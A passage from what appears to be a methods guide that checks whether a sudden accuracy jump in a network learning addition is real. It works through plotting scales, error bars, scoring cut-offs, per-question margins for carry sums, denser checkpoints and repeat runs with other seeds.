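| 40,000 | 55% | 98% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 86% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

A sensible order is to start with checks that need only the existing results and leave new training runs until last.

1. **Redraw the plot with linear and logarithmic axes.** The steps from 30,000 to 40,000 take up 20% of a linear axis that ends at 50,000, but less than 5% of a logarithmic axis that starts at 100. On the logarithmic axis, the jump looks like a cliff. A logarithmic vertical axis helps with the plateau, because it makes the sevenfold rise from 2% to 14% visible.

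2. **Add error bars.** With 400 sums, the 95% intervals are about 11–18% at step 30,000 and 50–60% at step 40,000. The jump is much too large to be sampling noise.

3. **Move the cut-off.** If an answer counts when its margin is above −1, the steepest rise comes between steps 10,000 and 30,000, while accuracy is still low. With a cut-off of +1, the share stays at zero until step 30,000 and reaches only 24% by the end. Most of the rise moves with the cut-off, so the early plateau was hiding steady improvement.

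4. **Look at each question's loss and margin.** At step 30,000, a histogram of the margins has a large group centred on −0.5 and a small one near −4. The small group turns out to be the 40 sums that need a carry. By step 40,000, the large group has moved by only 0.5, but the small one has moved to about +3. Of the 163 newly correct answers, 123 come from the slow drift of the large group and 40 from the sudden change in the small one.

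5. **Evaluate more checkpoints around the jump.** Checkpoints every 1,000 steps show that the large group's mean margin rises by 0.05 each time. The carry sums make nearly their whole move between steps 33,000 and 35,000, and their loss drops in the same interval, so the scoring cannot be the only cause. To find out whether the network now adds in a different way, one would have to examine its internals.

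6. **Repeat the run with other seeds.** In four new runs, the sums without a carry improve on almost the same schedule. The carry sums jump at steps 27,000, 38,000 and 44,000 in three of the runs, and not at all in the fourth. An average over the runs would turn these separate jumps into a gradual rise, so each run needs its own curve.
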